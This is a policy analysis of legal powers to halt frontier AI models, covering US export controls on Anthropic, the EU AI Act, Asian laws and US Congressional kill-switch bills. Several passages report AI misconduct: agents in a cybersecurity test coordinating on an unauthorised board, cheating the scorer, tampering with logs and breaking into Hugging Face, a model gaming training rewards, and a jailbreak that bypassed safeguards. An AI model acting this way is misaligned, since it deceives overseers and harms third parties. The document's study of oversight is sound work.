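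Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But it named the models it had tested, and outsiders could use most of them, so false claims would have been fairly easy to expose. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. The results do not show whether the same method, or a variation on it, could have drawn out abilities that only the new model had. Anthropic said this had not happened, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also said someone would probably find one eventually.

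An official who learned of a bypass three days after release could therefore reasonably have wanted time to investigate, just as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX on preliminary evidence. That reasoning supports a short pause much better than a licence requirement that applied "until further notice" or the refusal to tell the company what was wrong.

Several commentators with no reason to defend the administration took the security concern seriously. Mayer Brown doubted the legal theory but thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, ridiculed the evidence and concluded that there had been no jailbreak. He still wrote that the White House needs to be able to take such a model offline for a good reason, that it deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency, and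 that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic and asked for the restrictions to end.

The dispute was mostly about evidence and procedure, since Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It said the process should be transparent, fair, set out in statute and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block deployment only days before.

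The government has still given little evidence to support its account. At the July hearing, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. Without the assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Commerce had judged the safeguards too weak before Lutnick signed the letter.

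The parties also disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Officials complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the president's recent executive order on AI.

### The terms of the return

The first letter explained how to apply for a licence but not what Anthropic had to fix. In their letter of 18 June, the four House members asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement, how long it would take and who would decide. Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the government. By contrast, when the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service, airlines had a published list of corrections to make to each aircraft.

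Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

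The letter of 30 June went further and lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick did this after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its commentary on the deal *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

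Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of promises. It would give government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, so they could run their own tests before a broad release. It would share information about serious jailbreaks and send officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. It would also set aside staff and significant computing power for joint research and government testing.

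The original licence requirement halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by restricting foreign access to them. The terms that replaced it set conditions on Anthropic itself, covering models that did not yet exist and releases to anyone, American or foreign. No statute requires a developer to cooperate on protocols in order to sell its models, but the terms bind Anthropic because Lutnick can send another letter.

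Government pressure may not fully explain these promises. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years and said it wanted similar rules in law for every frontier developer. Some of the promises look like extensions of things it already did. The order mainly made withdrawing from them riskier. Before June, Anthropic could have ended its cooperation with CAISI and lost only some goodwill, but afterwards it risked losing its most valuable products.

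A defender of the 2022 claim can answer that setting conditions falls far short of operating a model, and the public record supports this. The reported terms did not give officials the weights or any authority to run the models. Anthropic designed and trained the new classifier, set the prices, and served the models from computers that it or its commercial partners controlled. An official with early access can question a model and record its answers, but cannot copy it or keep it running against the company's wishes. Anthropic could also have refused the terms and left both models switched off, a choice the Pewee Coal Company did not have in 1943.

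Officials nonetheless influenced some decisions that an operator normally makes, most plainly who may use the product. Lutnick approved a list of customers for Mythos 5 and could remove names from it. Officials kept a say over access even after the licence requirement ended, as Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to more of its Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

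They also influenced what Fable 5 would refuse to do. The change was narrow and concerned hacking, but the terms that reporters described did not limit which subjects future protocols might cover. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick described the negotiations as work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. There is no sign that he meant its political opinions. A later Commerce Secretary could use the same threat to try to change a model's political opinions, and the developer would have to decide whether resisting was worth another shutdown.

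The approved list also mattered because it included government agencies. From 26 June to 1 July, parts of the US government could use a model closely related to one that the government had taken away from the public. Tabarrok worried that governments would restrict civilians' use of nuclear technology and exempt themselves, and something like that happened for these five days, even though no official held the weights. The period was brief and the stated purpose was defensive. But unlike the War Production Board, which gained no gold from closing the mines, an authority that can cut off other users while keeping its own access gains something from a halt.

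### The GPT-5.6 delay and Executive Order 14,409

OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted the company to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. The next day, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers before they could use it. OpenAI was vaguer in its own announcement, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

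In effect, officials were helping to pick OpenAI's first customers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, complied with the arrangement but objected to it. He told employees in a memo that OpenAI had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model", and he wrote publicly that the process was not optimal. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

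Perez traces the government's influence over the release to voluntary testing agreements, the first of which dates from 2024. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing the launch with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so OpenAI was not only reacting to Anthropic's treatment. By late June, though, OpenAI knew what could happen to a developer that refused a request. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites reports that rival companies have also agreed to let the government approve who may use their most capable models.

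Stated federal policy rejected compulsory approval. President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter. It told officials to create a classified process for measuring AI models' ability in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials.

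Section 3(c) of the executive order says that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or pre-approval for developing or releasing new models. Axios credits Sacks with securing this voluntary approach to keep the biggest laboratories from capturing a licensing system. The disclaimer prevents officials from using section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but not from finding one elsewhere, and section 5 preserves any authority departments already have under other laws. Lutnick's demand for a licence was therefore consistent with the order's wording, though hard to reconcile with its purpose.

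Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed the finished voluntary framework in Washington on 4 August, but the White House said it would not publish the document (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. A smaller developer might not learn that its model was covered until it asked.

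At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the executive order's process. A company that refuses the voluntary review therefore risks an export letter, so the review works much like a licence for any company that takes the threat seriously. The executive order does not give developers the written criteria, decision deadline or right of appeal that a licensing statute could provide, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

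## The EU AI Act, and how few laws let an authority halt an AI system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, to demand that a company withdraw a model from the European market. It does not allow the Commission to halt a model's training, and no article lets officials seize a model and run it themselves. Few other AI laws give an authority even the power to demand a model's withdrawal.

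### From questions to recall

The relevant powers concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most chatbots and agents. Companies that offer the most advanced of these models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises them.

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission may ask a company for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Commission may appoint outside experts to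 do the testing, and may demand access to the model through an API or to its source code.

The power to halt a model is in Article 93. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a company reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a recall, although a recall is much harsher. A court would probably still expect good evidence, because EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate.

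Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that fails to comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But these articles don't let the Commission switch off the model itself, so a company willing to pay the fine could leave it running.

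### What the Commission has done so far

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, left the Commission's powers over models in place. It mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and education. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images.

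The Commission has used its power to request information, sending its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

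In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing.

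By early December the Commission had not announced any formal evaluation, withdrawal, recall or fine under these powers.

### Models in training and internal use

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, and the Act largely excludes such tests. Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission therefore cannot stop a training run. Its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model would also be poorly suited to that, because a model still in training is not yet on the market.

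The Act gives officials some information about training. A company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run. Once the model is on the market, its documentation must cover that whole life.

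Internal use is harder to classify. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission counts a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act would probably cover a developer that ran its customer support on an unreleased model. A developer that used the model only to help build the next one could argue that this was still research and development. The Commission's questions about the July incident suggest that it doesn't consider internal testing entirely outside its authority, but its interpretations don't bind the courts.

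Tamgen assumed that regulators could at least slow AI development. Under the Act, the Commission can keep a model from European customers, which makes developing it less profitable. But the developer can keep training the model, so the Act offers little protection against dangers that arise before release.

### How close an evaluation comes to custody

The Act does not give the Commission custody of a model or the power to operate it. But the Commission's rules for evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go beyond the APIs and source code mentioned in the Act. Evaluators may get access to the model weights and the computers that host the model, and may inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can demand access to everything the developer's own employees can access, and can require the developer to turn off any logging of the evaluators'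 activity.

These rules limit access to what suits the evaluation's objectives. They do not mention giving the Commission a copy of the weights, though "access to model weights" could perhaps be read to include one. Evaluators working on the developer's servers would run the model only to test it and would not have custody of it. If they received a copy, the Commission would have custody for as long as it kept the copy. With the logs off, the developer might not notice an evaluator copying the weights without permission.

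So Tamgen's legal premise holds in the EU, but the premise about ability is weaker than it was in 2022. The Commission still has few people for this work. Christoph described the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cited a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But the Commission can hire outside experts, and a small team can run a model if the developer has been told to give it full access.

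### A model whose safeguards fail

Suppose an American developer sells a model in the EU through an API, and researchers publish a reliable way to bypass its safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. The AI Office would probably start with an informal conversation. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

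The Commission might then send an Article 91 request for the developer's test results and an explanation of the failure. If the response left doubts, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists issued an alert, the AI Office could open an evaluation. A formal decision would specify what access the developer must provide and by when, and testers would try the method themselves.

If it worked, the developer might offer to train a better classifier, as Anthropic did in June. The Commission could make that promise binding and declare that it had no further grounds for action. This resembles Anthropic's bargain with Lutnick, except that a statute sets out the procedure and the promise has to address a systemic risk. A later Commission could not easily use the procedure to demand a change in the model's political opinions.

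If the developer offered nothing adequate, the Commission could request specific safeguards or, in an extreme case, a withdrawal or recall. Since the weights had never left the developer's servers, a withdrawal or recall would in practice mean cutting off European customers.

A developer that refused would face proceedings for a fine. It would receive the Commission's preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to answer them in up to 50 pages. This could take months, during which the model would still be on sale.

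The July 2026 regulation also lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These may include keeping a model off the market. As with the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX, preliminary evidence is enough, but it has to be evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A failed safeguard might not count as such evidence if the developer had assessed and reduced the risk as the Act requires.

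The interim power may also be open to legal challenge. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 don't mention it, and the Commission based its regulation on clauses that authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that the Commission used procedural rules to give itself a new power.

Even a successful recall would apply only to the EU, so the developer could still sell the model elsewhere and train a stronger one. Article 93 sets no conditions for lifting a recall, so the developer would probably have to negotiate the model's return, much as Anthropic did.

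### The stop button

Article 14 requires a high-risk AI system to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The supplier has to build the button, and the organisation using the system, known as the deployer, appoints the person who may use it. Government officials have no right to press it.

The reason is that the Act resembles product-safety law, in which a manufacturer fits the guard on a machine and inspectors decide whether the machine may stay on sale. National authorities can give the supplier of a dangerous high-risk system up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can impose restrictions themselves if the supplier doesn't comply. A recall can include disabling the system, so an authority can end its operation indirectly. But Perez points out that the articles on these measures don't mention the stop button.

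Deployers must also suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. The supplier writes the instructions and usually knows much more about the system, so a deployer may not recognise the danger. Responsibility can also pass to a company with less control. If a retailer puts its own name on a high-risk system, it takes on the supplier's duties, even though the original developer may still be running the underlying model. The developer must then help the retailer comply with the Act, but mainly with certifying the system rather than stopping it.

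Giving officials the stop button would create a different risk. Perez warns that attackers can also exploit a system that obeys anyone who plausibly claims the authority to stop it. The question is theoretical for now because the amendments postponed the duty to build the button until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

The EU's powers are unusual, even if they look modest. Perez compared forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own policies, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Perez counted any provision that let an authority order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required that a system be stoppable.

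Only three of the seven instruments provide for stopping an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. In the EU, private parties stop the system, so Korea and Vietnam are the only countries in the survey whose AI laws let an authority directly order a running system to stop. The other four instruments (two Chinese, one Korean and one Californian) cover a service or a particular use. The Californian law, for instance, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

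The survey's total of forty makes such powers look a little rarer than they are. It includes thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots, and four corporate policies, which could hardly give a government powers. The survey also leaves out export law, which the US government used against Anthropic, and laws on activities that merely use AI, such as a Texas law that lets officials suspend the authorisation of unsafe self-driving vehicles.

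California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, but neither law lets the agency that receives the report interrupt the model.

Halting development is even rarer, and the survey found only voluntary commitments to do it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in February it had rolled back some of the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding that the model was gaming its training rewards, and that in April it had frozen some of its training environments. It had not made either step public at the time.

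### Korea, Vietnam and China

| Law | Who may act | On what grounds | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | A running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of the law | The company's provision of the system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | The responsible state agency | A serious incident | A running system, or its place on the market |
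| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Several regulators | The company refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | The service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Several regulators | The company refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | The service |

Korea's older law has the clearest emergency power. An agency head can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, so there may be nothing to activate. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no organisation to support it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, allows an order only after an investigation has found a violation.

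Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, separates the company's duties from the regulator's powers more clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible agency can also demand a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems already running when the law took effect, officials can act on a risk of serious harm before any incident has occurred. That power lasts for a transitional period of 12 months, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance.

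The Chinese measures mainly control information. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections. The 2026 measures cover AI that imitates human interaction. If a company discovers a major security threat in such a service, it must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and keep the records. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, so the order to stop is the more serious sanction.

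Under all of these provisions, an authority orders someone else to stop. None mentions taking the weights or running the system, though they do not rule out seizure under other laws. No instrument in the survey specifies who may authorise a halted system to resume, or on what evidence.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The lack of legal powers would matter less if harmful AI systems were usually stopped anyway. To find out whether they are, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents from summaries and news reports. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements by personal judgement and by rules set before the final results.

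After 187 cases in which AI was incidental dropped out, 1,213 remained. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
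| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Government orders stopped the system in fewer than 5% of incidents. These orders include the 737 MAX grounding, which counts because flight-control software contributed to the crashes.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126. COMPAS, which scored defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of missing legal authority. Courts kept using it for years despite documented racial bias, and no institution had the job of suspending it.

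"No stop" includes cases where the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. For instance, a California shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one running into a small child, but the incident still counts as unstopped. The database also misses many harms that someone quietly prevented, which makes stops look rarer than they are.

The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Their agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mostly for their difficulty, and changed the coding of five.

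The finding about missing legal authority is the least certain. A rule set in advance classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the reasoning that victims mainly lacked a right to have it removed. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thought the main problem was that such content is hard to detect automatically would classify many of those cases as technical.

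Agentic systems show the opposite pattern. Of the 35 for which a stop was possible but absent, the technology was missing for 30 and the legal authority for only five. The group is small and consists mostly of vehicles and robots, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. But it suggests that a new power to order halts would often achieve little unless developers also had to build systems that can be stopped.

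The Hugging Face break-in happened after the study's data ended in May 2026. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, and until then a regulator would not have known which company to order to stop.

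## Bills in Congress that would let the government stop a model

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop running an AI model. Other members have since proposed several more. None had become law by early December, so an official who wants to halt a model still has to find an older statute that might authorize it, as Lutnick did in June.

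The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a universal way to cheat on the test. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They used the same message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face.

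Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI came forward on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One of the models involved was an advanced internal prototype. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

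A law meant to deal with incidents like these would have to cover unreleased models during a company's own tests. The EU's AI Act and American export controls are both weak in this area, and the bills in Congress vary a lot on this.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (House of Representatives, 2026). Its printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the drafters were probably not responding to it. That may explain why the bill fits the incident rather badly.

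The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others over an API or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This could include a large firm that builds its product on somebody else's model. It would not cover a developer that uses its models only internally, and probably not one that only publishes weights for others to run. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so the gaps might not be permanent.

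Covered companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. This duty may matter more than the power to give orders. In Perez's study of AI incidents, when nobody stopped an agentic system, it was usually because the technology to stop it was missing.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

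- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting access to its own weights without permission.

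Only the second of these requires any harm. The fourth is so broad that a chatbot that behaves oddly might technically meet it, so limiting its use would depend heavily on the bill's requirement that orders be proportionate.

All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and the bill counts only attempts made in a controlled environment. Homeland Security could argue that OpenAI's agents left that environment when they reached Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking a test. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

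The bill also requires the incident to have already happened, so Homeland Security could not issue an order based on a prediction alone. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the power more broadly, as applying to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

An order can restrict a model without shutting it down completely. When Homeland Security writes its rules, it must consider milder steps, such as slowing a model's output, disabling one of its abilities or moving a service that depends on it to an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

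The company carries out the order itself, and officials get no direct access to its servers to stop or run the model. The company must then preserve the weights and the telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security checks compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

The duty to preserve weights is the opposite of the FTC's order that Everalbum delete its models. Preserving the weights helps investigators find out what went wrong, but it also leaves the dangerous model intact on the company's disks. Nothing in the bill transfers the weights to the government. An order "may include" the listed actions, so a Secretary could claim that it may include others. A court would probably not read that phrase to cover seizing a model or directing its use, though the sponsors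 could easily rule out that reading in the text.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A company that disobeys the order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance to be heard. At that rate, a company that only just met the bill's revenue threshold could owe a full year's revenue from the system after 25 days. The largest developers could afford to disobey for longer, but Homeland Security could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

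The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting a model. A company that fixed the problem would have no stated right to switch its model back on and would have to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act deals much better with how a halt ends. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Trahan has since revised it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws, require developers to report more incidents, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists the revised bill among three that would let the government block dangerous models.

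The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

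The power would cover development and internal use, so a Secretary could have used it against OpenAI's prototype before release. Tamgen's assumption that a regulator could slow development itself is wrong under the EU's AI Act but would be correct under this bill.

The Secretary would normally have to act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order needs a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding.

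Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer meets those criteria or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

Under these terms, Lutnick would have had to state his basis in the June dispute and tell Anthropic what to fix. He could still have asked for cooperation on future models, but once the danger from Fable 5 had passed, he could not lawfully have kept the model offline to get that cooperation. Anthropic would have had little help from the courts. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, and one provisional order could have lasted the entire 18 days of the dispute.

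Anthropic could have asked for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must show the evidence and justify the order. But the Secretary appoints the hearing officer and has 30 days to decide. The bill also creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary must consult but may overrule.

The July text does not let officials take a model's weights or run the model themselves, but it does let them set detailed limits on how the developer runs it. An order can apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, and can depend on whether the developer has installed specified safeguards. A Secretary could therefore approve some customers and exclude others, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5, but with clear statutory authority. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so an order could bar the public from using a model while government agencies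 kept using it, as Tabarrok feared.

One clause would limit officials outside the Commerce Department by making the emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue to block any other attempt. The clause might have stopped an export-control letter like Lutnick's, but it covers only restrictions based on that risk. A later Secretary could say that foreign military intelligence, the ground Lutnick cited, is a different reason.

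Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to 10 years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it. By default, the order would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs.

### Approval before release

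Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts, by contrast, a company could release a model unless someone stopped it. Independent verification organisations would test models under the MONITOR Act, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. However, the licence requirement would be new in law, and it conflicts with the policy the president stated in Executive Order 14409.

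Requiring approval makes an official's job easier in one respect, since the developer has to wait and the government does not have to notice a danger in time and prove it. This is safer if the testers are competent, and it gives the regulator leverage over every release instead of only those that go wrong.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government didn't finish the review in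 time.

The choice of reviewer matters for Tamgen's 2022 claim, which assumes that regulators could do nothing with an AI system. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, which is probably right for classified threats. But the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, so it has the staff to use a model that is good at hacking and a reason to want one. Even though access for testing would not give the NSA custody of a model, Tamgen's assumption would be plainly false of that agency.

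Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz worked on a different compromise. In September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described it as a revived AI safety bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) appears to cover the same bill. The draft it describes would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Companies would accept federal power to stop a release in exchange for escaping a growing number of state rules.

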